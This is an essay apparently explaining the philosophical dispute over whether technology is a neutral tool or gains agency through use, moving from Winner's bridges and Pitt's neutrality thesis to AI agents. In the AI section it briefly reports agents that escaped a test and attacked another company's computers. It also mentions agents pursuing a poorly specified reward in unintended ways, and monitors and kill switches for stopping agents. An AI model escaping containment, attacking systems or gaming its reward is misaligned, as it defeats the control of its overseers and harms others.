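# Is technology only a tool that people misuse, or does agency emerge from use?

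## What the dispute is about

Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about what part technology plays in human action. Some think a machine is a tool people use for their own ends, and that people are responsible for whatever good or harm follows. Others think a thing can come to act, in some sense, by itself once people use it, live with it and rely on it. The disagreement is older than computers, but journalists, engineers and politicians have joined it since AI systems began to carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

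Suppose two colleagues disagree about the program that now answers their office's mail. One says it is only a tool, which does what people set it to do and could be unplugged if it ever made trouble. The other says this was true the week it arrived, but that it acts more in its own right the more people live with it. Since then, she says, the office has given it the calendar, the address book and permission to send letters without asking. The staff have begun to wonder aloud what it will think of things, and nobody is quite sure what would stop working if they turned it off.

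Her colleague holds the tool view, that technology has no agency (very roughly, the capacity to act) of its own and that danger comes only from what people do with it. She holds the agency-from-use view, that a thing can gain some kind of agency because people use it, relate to it or set it running.

The more familiar view is that technology is only a tool. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complained of constantly hearing that phrase, usually followed by the claim that it only matters how people use it. Philosophers call a similar position the instrumental view, on which engineers provide the means and other people choose the ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, people who hold this view often blame bad consequences on a technology's users rather than on the technology or its developers. The instrumental view usually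 comes with the neutrality thesis, the claim that artifacts (objects people intentionally make for a purpose) do not and cannot embody moral values.

### Three claims inside the tool view

The office worker who says "it's only a tool" is making three claims at once:

- the no-agency claim: technology has no agency of its own;
- the misuse claim: all danger from technology comes from how people use it;
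- the off-switch claim: people can always switch it off.

They sound like one thought, and people tend to accept or reject them together. But none of them follows from the others.

Whether a technology has agency and whether people can stop it are separate questions. A burst dam has no agency, but nobody can switch it off. A dog has aims of its own, and its owner can still put it on a leash. Deciding whether a machine such as an AI system is an agent therefore does not settle whether its operators can shut it down. Technology can also cause harm when it has no agency and its user does nothing wrong, as when a new car's brakes fail on a hill. An engineer or inspector may have been careless, but blaming them moves the blame from use to manufacture. That is a wider claim than the one about misuse, and it needs its own defence.

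People in the current dispute do hold one claim without the other. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) responded with *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He saw a much higher risk in people who train AI for destructive missions and send it out on them, which is a softened form of the misuse claim. His reason for not fearing the AI itself, however, is that any system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This attributes values and something like a choice to a future machine, so Franzen reaches the misuse claim through reasoning that conflicts with the no-agency claim.

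The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton combine the claims in a similar way in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner a modest kind of agent. They also write that the greatest threat for now may come from how humans design, train, use and misuse AI systems. Their list includes design and training, which a strict version of the misuse claim leaves out.

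*Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from a line by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The line supports the claim that technology has no agency, but has no bearing on whether anyone can turn the tool off.

President Trump has said, about switching off AI systems, that people will "always have something to stop them". Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, replied that there is no single plug to pull, because a company can turn off individual servers but a very capable system runs across many computers. This reply does not depend on whether the system is an agent, since it would apply equally to a payment network.

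### Four senses of agency

The no-agency claim is the hardest of the three to assess because "agency" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in the broadest sense, agency is virtually everywhere, since anything that affects something else can count as acting on it. Philosophers usually mean the much narrower capacity to act intentionally, which most of them connect closely with acting for reasons. Four senses matter for the dispute about technology.

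| Sense | What it takes | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agency | Making a difference to what happens | A hammer drives in a nail | It selects nothing |
| Goal-directed agency | Selecting actions because of their effects, and changing them when the effects would change | A thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one | It has no beliefs about the room and no desire for warmth |
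| Intentional agency | Acting for reasons, on the basis of beliefs and desires | A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out and expects somebody to open | Nobody seriously holds it responsible for the paint |
| Moral agency | Being the kind of thing that people can hold responsible | An adult breaks a promise | |

Some cases don't fit neatly into the table's categories. A thermostat is at best a marginal case of goal-directed agency. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, because nothing in the device registers that the heater's effect has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter account by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), on which even a minimal agent must keep itself in existence through its own metabolism, so a bacterium qualifies but an artificial system does not. Dogs are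 also hard to classify. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, while others think we may ascribe them to an animal whenever this best explains what it does.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, from representing one's surroundings, through planning and learning, to working without outside control, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser extent. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, has them to a low degree. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and starts when dust builds up. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it has no agency of this kind.

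Much of the dispute arises because people use "agency" in different senses without noticing. One person says that the smartphone has agency because it has changed how families eat dinner. Another calls this absurd because a phone has no desires and can't be held responsible for anything. Both are right, since the first means causal agency and the second means intentional and moral agency. They could agree on every fact about phones and still disagree about whether phones have agency.

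Shifting between senses of "agency" does more damage within a single argument. People easily move from "the program pursues a goal" to "the program wants this", and then to "the program is to blame", although the evidence may support only the first statement. Defenders of the tool view make the same mistake in reverse when they infer that a machine cannot work towards a result against opposition because it has no desires. A chess program has no desires, but it still counters most of the moves an opponent makes to stop it from winning.

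According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central question in philosophers' debate over whether technology can be a moral agent is how to understand agency. Bruno Latour, the best-known defender of agency in things, counted anything that makes a difference to a system as an agent. A hammer is an agent by that standard, which won't satisfy critics who associate agency with responsibility. The encyclopedia's entry also warns that people often call technologies moral agents as a rhetorical way of insisting that they are not neutral. Such talk conflates the ideas that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they meet the criteria for moral agency. A person can believe that a technology invites some actions and hinders others without calling it an agent.

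### Three ways in which use might produce agency

Defenders of the agency-from-use view do not all have the same process in mind.

- By joining: a person and a thing together form a composite agent, a single actor with goals that neither had alone.
- By attribution: people treat a responsive thing as though it were alive, and so give it attributed agency, which is agency that people ascribe to a thing whether or not it has any.
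- By building on: in deployment, people put a system to work with particular goals, memory, permissions and connections, and the equipped system can then do things that the bare one could not.

The word "agency" sometimes refers only to how people perceive a system, not to how it works internally. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's autonomy, its technical ability to operate without human intervention, from its agency, which it defines by how far people perceive the system as an influential participant in creative work. A program could therefore gain agency with no change to its code if the artist using it began to treat it as a partner.

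### Language models and AI agents

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, which are programs that produce text by rules no programmer wrote out. Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. The developers feed the network a vast amount of text and have it predict missing or following words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that turn out to be correct.

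The result is a very large collection of numbers. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, it produces a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and then stops. Chai and Railton write that such a model has "no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts". The tool view fits rather well at this stage, because the model only produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

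Four additions turn a language model into what engineers call an AI agent. The first is a goal, which is often just a sentence from the user. The second is a set of tools, which are other programs that the model's output can trigger, such as a web browser or a payment form. The third is memory. The model works only from its context window, the text it can process at one time, so anything else has to come from storage. *Memorix* (2026) explains that in programming agents, some stored instructions enter the context window in full before work begins, while other files enter only when the agent opens them. The fourth is a loop that feeds the results of each action back to the model. Developers call the software that connects these parts scaffolding.

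Chai and Railton use the example of a person who asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for Friday evening. The scaffolding puts the request into the context window, along with descriptions of the available tools and notes on films the user has liked. The model generates tokens that form a request, in a fixed format, to look up the showings. The scaffolding recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model continues from this longer text and may next request reviews. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an order for a seat, followed by a marker that ends the turn. A new note about the user's taste can be stored for next time.

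Because of the additions, a model that would otherwise have answered with a paragraph about cinemas has spent somebody's money. Its weights need not change at any point in this process.

Engineers define an agent mainly by the loop it runs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a system to observe, keep track of its situation, choose, act and adapt to the outcome as it works on a task. This excludes a single call to a model and a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes an agent as a controller that turns intentions into procedures, not only as a generator of text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also requires learning from experience. All of these definitions concern something close to goal-directed agency. Calling a program an agent in this sense makes no claim about beliefs or blame, though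 people outside the field often assume it does.

Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly set the end goals, while the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Defenders of the tool view will point to the person who asked for the ticket and to whoever connected the payment form, while those who think agency emerges from use will point to the choice of film, which no person made.

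## The case that tools are neutral and only people act

The argument that people, not tools, are responsible for harm is much older than software, and its best-known form concerns guns. "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg summarizes the reasoning that guns serve equally well to defend life and to take it, so the only important question is who uses them and for what. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued similarly in a talk quoted in The Marginalian's *Noam Chomsky on the Purpose of Education* (2012), calling technology "basically neutral" because a hammer "doesn't care" whether somebody uses it to build a house or a torturer uses it to crush a skull.

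Defenders of neutrality can argue that if a carpenter and then a torturer use the same hammer, one result is good and the other terrible. Only the person has changed, so whatever makes the moral difference must lie in the person. A hammer in a drawer does no good or harm. People also use things for purposes far from those their makers intended. In *Technology and Neutrality*, the philosopher Sybren Heyndels (2023) quotes two examples from the mathematician Hannah Fry: engineers invented GPS for launching nuclear missiles and it now helps to deliver pizzas, while torturers have used pop music by playing it on repeat.

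But the same kind of comparison can also keep the people fixed and change the object. Feenberg's example is Japan, where European traders introduced guns. Members of the upper class learned to kill with the sword from childhood, and their rule rested on that skill. With a gun, an untrained person could kill a samurai, so guns could threaten aristocratic rule without any change in people's intentions. The Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of the gun makers, apparently because it feared that subversives would get hold of guns.

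A defender of the tool view can accept all of this, because it shows only that guns make a difference to what happens, which is causal agency and uncontroversial. *The Question of the Neutrality of Technology* (1996), a doctoral dissertation, separates causal neutrality from neutrality in value. Artifacts are not causally neutral, because they determine what a user must physically do, whatever the user's purpose. Whether they are neutral in value is a further question, and the one philosophers have mostly debated.

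### Pitt's argument

People assert the neutrality thesis far more often than they argue for it. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, who put the gun slogan in the title of a 2014 article. Heyndels sets out his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artifacts embodied moral values, it would have to be possible to identify those values empirically, by examining the artifacts.
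2. Nobody can identify moral values empirically in artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts do not embody moral values.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Pitt argues mostly for the claim that nobody can find the values. He imagines somebody saying, with the drawings of a road overpass in front of us, that the overpass embodies its builder's racism, and he asks where the racism is. We can point to the arrow that gives the height, but that is a number, and the drawings contain many others, such as the depth of the roadbed. He sees bricks, stones and pavement in the finished road, and he asks whether the values have colours and how much they weigh.

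Pitt also asks whose values a technology would embody. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), recounts Pitt's example of the Virginia Tech football stadium. The same stadium is a symbol of prestige to the university's president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and a symbol of everything good about the university to the students.

These examples rest on Pitt's definition of a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, and one that motivates action. Endorsing something and feeling moved to act on it are things that people do. An engineer may build a safe bridge because she values safety, but on this definition the value belongs to her and not to the bridge.

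As a fallback, Pitt argues that if critics mean only that technology reflects the value judgements behind human decisions, their claim is true but trivial. Any decision made under uncertainty involves values, because somebody has to judge which mistakes would be worse. For example, engineers considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling must decide how sure they need to be that it is safe, and the ceiling will reflect that judgement. The result of every other human decision reflects values in the same way.

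He also has a moral motive, since he thinks blaming machines excuses people. In an earlier book he wrote that "those who fear reified technology really fear men". Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, quotes this as an example of his rhetoric, but it is also a fair statement of the tool view.

### Robert Moses's low bridges

The overpass in Pitt's example comes from the most famous argument on the other side. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner discussed some two hundred low overpasses that Robert Moses had ordered on Long Island, New York. Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, he wanted the overpasses too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, could not reach the beaches. If so, he built racial exclusion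 into the road, and no guard or law was needed to enforce it.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro relied on interviews with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who remembered stopping his car to measure a bridge with his arm. Koppelman was speaking almost half a century after Moses gave the order.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story of Moses's bridges was "counterfactual" and had become a parable. He compared its retelling to a game of Chinese whispers. In one German article that he quotes, Moses has become an architect and the parkways are the only way to the beaches, neither of which Winner had written. A more serious objection to Winner's original version is that buses could take many other roads to the beaches, yet black visitors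 were still rare at Jones Beach, so the bridges can hardly explain their absence. Latour (2022) notes a more ordinary reason for the height, which is that Moses's plans explicitly aimed to keep trucks off the parkways. This doesn't rule out a racist motive, but it means that nobody can infer one from the height alone.

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges the same year with an article that listed the bridges in its title among the "urban legends" of their field. Woolgar had already complained that Winner treated one effect of the bridges as definitive, when other people telling the story might choose different ones. Joerges agreed that versions of the story multiplied, but he thought Woolgar and his followers were no longer discussing bridges and buses, only texts. He replied to Woolgar and Cooper again in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (Joerges, 1999). Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026)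 still discuss the bridges before analyzing social media algorithms.

Who is right about Moses matters little to the neutrality thesis. Pitt holds that artifacts *cannot* embody values, and most of his critics take the thesis in that sense. Heyndels calls this the strong version, on which technological artifacts necessarily do not embody moral values. A single possible exception is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, so an invented bridge would do as well as a real one. The critics also don't have to show that every artifact embodies values, so they can agree with Chomsky that a hammer is neutral.

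Pitt could hold his position even if the story about Moses's bridges were true. He can grant that Moses was a racist who ordered low bridges for racist reasons, and still say that the racism was in Moses rather than in the bridges. He and Winner disagree about how to describe such a case, which archival evidence won't settle.

Heyndels also describes a weak version of neutrality, in which artifacts can embody moral values, but those values always conflict and cancel out. He doubts that anyone can make sense of such a calculation, and there is no obvious reason why the values should cancel out every time. Biological weapons seem hard to reconcile with this view. Shrader-Frechette argues that a technology cannot be neutral if people designed it for indiscriminate killing and nobody can use it in a way that thwarts that purpose. Even Chomsky partly concedes this in his interview with Malkin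 in *Technology in a Free Society*. He said that research into biological warfare might one day find some good use, but called this "a remote contingency", since its products would mainly be designed to harm.

Many people who call technology neutral probably mean only that most tools can serve good ends and bad ones, which is a milder claim than either version. That is true of hammers and knives, and the critics don't dispute it.

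### Whether the definition decides the matter

Miller first objects that Pitt's definition begs the question. If a value is by definition somebody's endorsement, then no material object could contain one, and inspecting the overpass could not change that. Miller proposes defining a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition also allows for values that don't move anyone to act. For example, a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

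The complaint is sound, but it achieves less than Miller wants. It removes a bad reason for thinking that artifacts cannot embody values, without supplying a reason to think that they do. Heyndels agrees that Pitt begs the question and then points to what seems to me the deeper mistake, if one may put it so bluntly:

 a value is the thing people endorse, and Pitt has confused it with the endorsing. Fairness, loyalty and safety are values in this sense. People can endorse them, live by them or go against them. Once values are understood like this, it makes sense to ask whether a flight of steps goes against fairness to wheelchair users, and the answer depends on the steps.

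Miller also argues against the requirement that embodied values be identifiable. He imagines a blind woman who loves archery but cannot recognise a good archer in front of her, even though the archer embodies excellence. He adds that values in technology often work best when nobody notices them, as with the bars that divide a city bench into seats and so stop homeless people from lying down.

Heyndels rightly rejects both points. The woman might well recognise a good archer from the way he talks, or by feeling how steadily he draws the bow. More importantly, something can be identifiable even if not everyone can identify it. A reader who cannot program can't tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer could. People could also discover a value that they seldom notice. To refute the requirement, Miller would need an embodied value that nobody could ever identify,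 and he doesn't offer one. Heyndels doesn't endorse the requirement either, since Pitt never explains who must be able to identify the value, but he thinks the argument fails for a different reason.

### Finding a function

Heyndels argues that Pitt's case for neutrality fails because Pitt looks for values among bricks and pavement, treating an artifact as only a physical object. A full account of a hammer's mass, shape and position would leave out that it is a hammer. People make artifacts for a purpose, so nobody can describe one as an artifact without mentioning its function. One sign of this is that an artifact can be a bad example of its kind, as a hammer with a loose head is, whereas a stone can only be bad for some purpose.

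Researchers regularly discover what things are for, and their findings are empirical even though a function has no weight to measure. Biologists establish what hearts are for. Historians search records to learn why somebody built a thing, which is what Joerges and Winner were arguing about. Sociologists even find functions that nobody intended. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity although no member has ever thought of it that way.

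Heyndels then moves from functions to values. The Dutch built sea dikes to protect people from floods, and some cities have put spikes on benches to keep homeless people off them. We can approve or disapprove of such purposes. When an artifact's original purpose is morally good or bad, and most people keep using it for that purpose, Heyndels says the artifact embodies the corresponding value. The value can change if the use changes. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of the reasons people kept making it.

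The part about functions is convincing, because Pitt's way of looking for racism in an overpass would also fail to show that the object is an overpass. Miller borrows a good comparison from the philosopher John Searle. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share certain beliefs, but it is objectively a five-dollar bill, and a person who doubts it is mistaken. Its value isn't located in any particular part of the paper.

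The step from functions to values is weaker. A historian finds in the records what some people wanted, and Pitt never denied that people want things. Miller's own examples have the same weakness. He mentions the design documents for a computer game meant to teach girls programming, which list autonomy and gender equity among the game's aims, and he says that anyone can read the value of safety off a "danger" sign. As Heyndels points out, a defender of neutrality will answer that the paint and metal have no attitude toward the message.

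Miller suggests a better principle, that an artifact embodies a value if it has physical features that a value-laden function requires and that nothing else could reasonably justify. Bench dividers may not meet this test, because they also help old people stand up. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz described, do meet it, because only the purpose of mass murder explains their design. They had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to work faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, since there would be no mourners to receive them.

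How much of the neutrality thesis is true depends on what "embody" means. If an object embodies a value only when the value exists in it independently of what people think or intend, Pitt is right that objects embody no values, and by that standard a five-dollar bill embodies no monetary value either. If an object embodies a value when it has a good or bad function that people can discover and that shaped how it was made, the strong version of the thesis is false. Pitt's critics mean something closer to the second definition, and they seem to have little reason to accept the first.

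Pitt's position still has supporters. He restated it in *Technology Ethics* (Robson and Tsou, 2023), a textbook that pairs his chapter with an opposing one by David Morrow. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compared the two chapters in *The Ethics of Technology* and preferred Pitt's, partly because it keeps responsibility with the people and institutions that choose, use and regulate technologies.

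### Choices that come before use

Morrow argues that technologies change people's incentives by making some things easier and others harder. Because people respond to incentives, technologies push behaviour in particular directions, with good or bad results that users may not have intended. This argument avoids the question of where values are located. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi correctly reply that it doesn't prove that technology has values of its own, but the argument does count against the idea that results depend only on what users want.

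Before anyone uses a thing, other people have decided much of what it will do. Feenberg finds such decisions even in refrigerators. American ones are large because families shop by car, while small ones are far more common in European cities, where many people live alone and shop on foot. The choice of cooling gas looked purely technical until scientists showed that the gas was destroying the ozone layer. More responsible use by households could not have solved that problem, which governments addressed with a treaty that forced manufacturers to replace the gas.

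Sometimes the earlier choice harms the user. In 2009 a widely watched video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but failed to follow a black man's. Miller compares it with early colour film, which rendered dark skin poorly. Laboratories calibrated their prints against a standard card showing a white woman. The man in front of the camera was not misusing it, and its makers may have meant no harm. Heyndels would still say that such a camera goes against fairness, and that ignorance does not always excuse its designers.

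Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artifacts last. People can reverse most decisions when they change their minds, but a decision built in concrete keeps its effect after its maker has died and opinion has turned against him. His main example is again Moses's bridges, which he says still restrict black New Yorkers. This argument, unlike the one about what is possible, depends on the history, and Miller openly assumes the disputed version. The New York subway is a safer example. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. A defender of Pitt might reply that laws and customs last too, though a legislature can repeal a law in an afternoon.

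Pitt can accept most of these cases and reply that designers are people too, so still only people act. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that technology has no agency, but it gives up the version of the slogan in which only the user matters. It also weakens his worry about excuses, because makers can use neutrality as an excuse just as users can blame the machine. Gun companies say that they merely supply a tool. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, admitted in his memoirs that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their task, which he attributed to technology's seeming moral neutrality.

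### Carrying values and acting

None of this makes an artifact an agent. A sea dike embodies the value of safety if anything does, but people put it there, and it doesn't select its actions or change them when the sea rises. Heyndels says explicitly that his conclusion doesn't let anyone shift responsibility onto "some kind of non-human agency". On his account, the values in artifacts come from what people intended or culpably failed to consider, and they remain answerable for both.

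Chomsky's remark that a hammer doesn't care how people use it confuses whether a tool has intentional agency with whether it is neutral. The remark is a good reason to deny that the hammer has intentional agency, but a poor reason to call it neutral, since a gas chamber doesn't care either and isn't neutral. Critics confuse the same two questions when they call a bridge an agent because it favours some people over others.

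A person can reject the neutrality thesis and still hold that technology has no agency, as Heyndels does of existing technology. Anyone who thinks things act needs a separate argument, such as Latour's that a gun and the person holding it act together.

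## The case that AI is a tool like any other

A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it, so hardly anyone claims that it acts on its own. An AI agent that buys a cinema ticket is a harder case, because it picks the film and the seat after its user has stopped typing. People who call such an agent a tool have to explain either why picking a film this way isn't acting, or why we shouldn't call it acting even if we could.

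### Jensen Huang and other public defenders

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen wrote bluntly that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The claim that AI has no goals is hard to maintain about an AI agent, since a goal is part of what makes a model an agent. Jensen Huang, the most prominent defender of the tool view today, doesn't claim that agents lack goals.

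Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. In an interview that the New York Times published on 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein asked him about AI agents that had broken out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company's computers. According to 冷眸's Chinese account, *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), Huang answered that an agent is software that makes a plan and optimizes towards an objective function, a formula people have given it to score how well it is doing. He saw nothing mysterious in several agents working together, because engineers have coordinated many running programs for years. He objected to the word "relentless" because persistence takes willpower and computers have only electrical power. He added that programmers have talked for decades of spawning and killing a "process", and that renaming the process an "agent" does not make it a person.

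Huang therefore denies that AI has a will, which is a large part of intentional agency. But he describes AI agents as planning towards an objective, which suggests at least the beginnings of goal-directed agency. In March 2025 he also said that agentic AI "basically means you have an AI that has agency" (BizTech, 2025). According to private notes on a speech he gave later that year, *NVIDIA GTC Washington, D.C. Keynote with CEO Jensen Huang*, he contrasted Excel, a tool that people use, with AI agents, which he described as workers. Fortune (2026) told anxious employees that agents are "simply instruments", but the phrase was the magazine's. Huang had said that the purpose of a job is not the same as the tasks and tools that go into it.

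Huang's position on control assumes that society can still close a laboratory, but not that its staff can always stop the software. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) takes its title from his advice to companies that cannot control a system. When Klein pointed out that the escaped agents had never been a product, Huang replied that if laboratories really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

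Nvidia also released its own software for restraining agents that month. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes one part that restricts an agent's access to files and networks, and another that monitors the agent from separate hardware and, according to Nvidia, can stop it within milliseconds. Someone who holds the tool view can accept this, since circular saws also have guards. Hong notes that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development stays fast, and that demand for protection against rogue agents would also help its sales.

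Franzen doesn't fully fit the tool view either. If a powerful AI turned on humanity, he expects people would fight back with many tools, among them "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs". He treats these AIs as tools and the hostile one as an adversary, although both could be the same kind of software.

### Aims that come from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, gives a fuller argument for Huang's idea that software pursues only the purposes people give it. Rehak distinguishes agency from mere behaviour. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems fail the first condition because people set their purposes.

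Rehak applies the same reasoning to machines that engineers call autonomous. The word originally meant only that a machine had more flexibility in how it reached a goal than, say, a conveyor belt. A self-driving car may choose when to change lanes, but it doesn't choose where to go. He would rather call this automated driving.

Rehak attributes the unpredictability of a chatbot's replies to randomness that developers deliberately build in, rather than to a choice by the chatbot. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random according to them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring candidate. Each candidate's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score divided by the temperature. If there are only two candidates,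 with scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Close to zero, it is drawn almost every time, and most of the apparent spontaneity disappears.

Rehak is right that this randomness gives the system no agency. A person who made every decision by rolling dice would have less agency as a result. But it doesn't follow that the output is a design decision. A café owner who rolls dice to choose the day's soup chooses the menu and the method, but not the particular soup. With a language model, nobody wrote the list of likely words either, because their scores come from the trained weights. Rehak's statement that the outcomes of AI systems are "primarily the result of design decisions" is fair as a remark about who should answer for them, but it leaves out most of the process that produces a particular sentence.

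His point that AI systems are otherwise deterministic doesn't settle much, because many philosophers think human decisions could have causes reaching back before birth and still be decisions.

A larger difficulty is that an aim can come from outside and still belong to the one who has it. A sheepdog herds because breeders selected for herding over generations and a trainer shaped its behavior with whistles and rewards. The farmer decides which field to clear. Yet the dog plainly wants to get round the sheep and will find its own way past a fallen tree to do so. People get their appetites from evolution and many of their ambitions from their parents, so if an aim had to originate with its owner, it is hard to see how anyone could have one.

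A defender of Rehak could answer that evolution has no purposes to impose, and that parents do have purposes but cannot simply install them in their children. A daughter raised to take over the farm may reconsider at twenty and become a dentist, whereas software, on this view, never reconsiders what it is for. This is a better argument, but it shifts the question from where a system's aims come from to whether the system can examine and reject them. A system might have or lack that ability whatever the origin of its aims.

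People also don't always give a system the aim they intend. In 冷眸's account, Huang himself says that an agent optimizes towards its reward and will take the most direct path if its goal is incompletely defined. Developers may then have set a reward that leads the system to do things nobody wanted. The system's aim still came from outside, in that people caused it, but it was not a purpose any of them had.

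Rehak adds that manufacturers adjust and correct a system when it doesn't fulfil its purpose, which he takes as further evidence that it is a tool. But employers also retrain their staff, so this kind of correction isn't unique to tools.

### Capacities that AI may lack

The historian Yuval Harari said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025), a visiting research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, replies that an agent acts with "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", and that machines are not currently capable of these.

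Her list follows the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. Roughly, people form intentions, anticipate the likely results, and hold their conduct to their own standards as they act. They can also reflect on whether they are good at what they are doing and whether it is worth doing.

It is hard to deny that AI has some of these in some sense. An agent that compares showings before it orders a seat is looking ahead in some way. Huang describes agents that carry out a task, review how it went and save the more efficient method for next time, which at least resembles self-correction. Even Chai and Railton's vacuum cleaner learns a map, so Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation is too strong.

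Margaryan could reply that these are imitations, and that a program reviewing its own work is only doing more computation, with no one there who cares about the result. Artists often make a similar complaint. Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?*, quotes the musician Nick Cave's response to a song that ChatGPT had written in his style: "Data doesn't suffer." If agency requires experience, the case against AI agency is stronger, since buying a ticket is no evidence that a system feels anything. But the argument then depends on consciousness rather than on forethought and self-correction, and Margaryan offers no evidence about consciousness.

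Her standard also excludes babies and probably dogs, because they don't reflect on whether what they're doing is worthwhile. That doesn't make a dog a tool, or mean that it does only what its owner intends. Showing that AI lacks human agency therefore doesn't show that it is a tool. Harari worries that AI could take power away from people, and a system might do that by selecting actions for their effects, without reflecting on itself.

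Margaryan's purpose is largely practical. She objects to calling AI a collaborator because this puts people and artifacts on the same level, and she wants people to keep setting the goals. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas in support, who argue that AI systems should be developed as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. This advice makes most sense if developers could build something other than a tool, since nobody needs to urge manufacturers to develop hammers as tools. Ober and Tasioulas may well be right about what developers ought to do, even if some developers have already done otherwise.

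### Who takes the blame

Rehak also objects to the word "agent" because it diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy AI systems for their own purposes. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson emphasizes this problem more in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. She observes that people often use AI to blur accountability, though she doesn't think this is inevitable. A bank clerk may tell a customer that the system turned down her loan, and an officer could likewise blame the system for a strike on the wrong building. Bryson writes that mystifying AI may contribute to harms including war crimes.

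Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply the argument to government offices. An official answers to a superior, who answers to another, and in a democracy the chain ends with elected politicians. The chain works because superiors can penalize officials, who want promotion and don't want to spend part of a limited life in prison. Superiors have no comparable way to penalize software, so any responsibility that officials pass to an AI system disappears. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement where this happens an "ethics sink".

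Schmitz and Bryson insist that ethics sinks result from how people choose to design the technology and the office. Believing otherwise can make the problem worse, because officials who think all AI is opaque may buy a system that doesn't keep adequate records. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that an office keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure staff can check the systems they work with, and introduce AI only where this doesn't damage the office's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public good in the long run.

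The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a similar distinction in her 2006 paper "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents". She argued that computers can't be moral agents because they have no mental states and so never intend to act. But she didn't think they were neutral, because designers build purposes into them that continue to affect people. When somebody acts with a computer, the designer's intentions, the system's design and the user's intentions all contribute to the result, but only the designer and the user can be held responsible for it.

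The argument from blame does not prove that AI is not an agent. A tobacco company might escape some blame if lung cancer turned out to run in families, but this has no bearing on whether it does. Calling something an agent also doesn't by itself excuse anybody. Owners are answerable for their dogs, and employers for much of what their staff do at work. Even if a bank's software did decide something, it doesn't follow that the bank is not responsible. People can also make excuses by calling something a tool, as the gun companies' defence shows.

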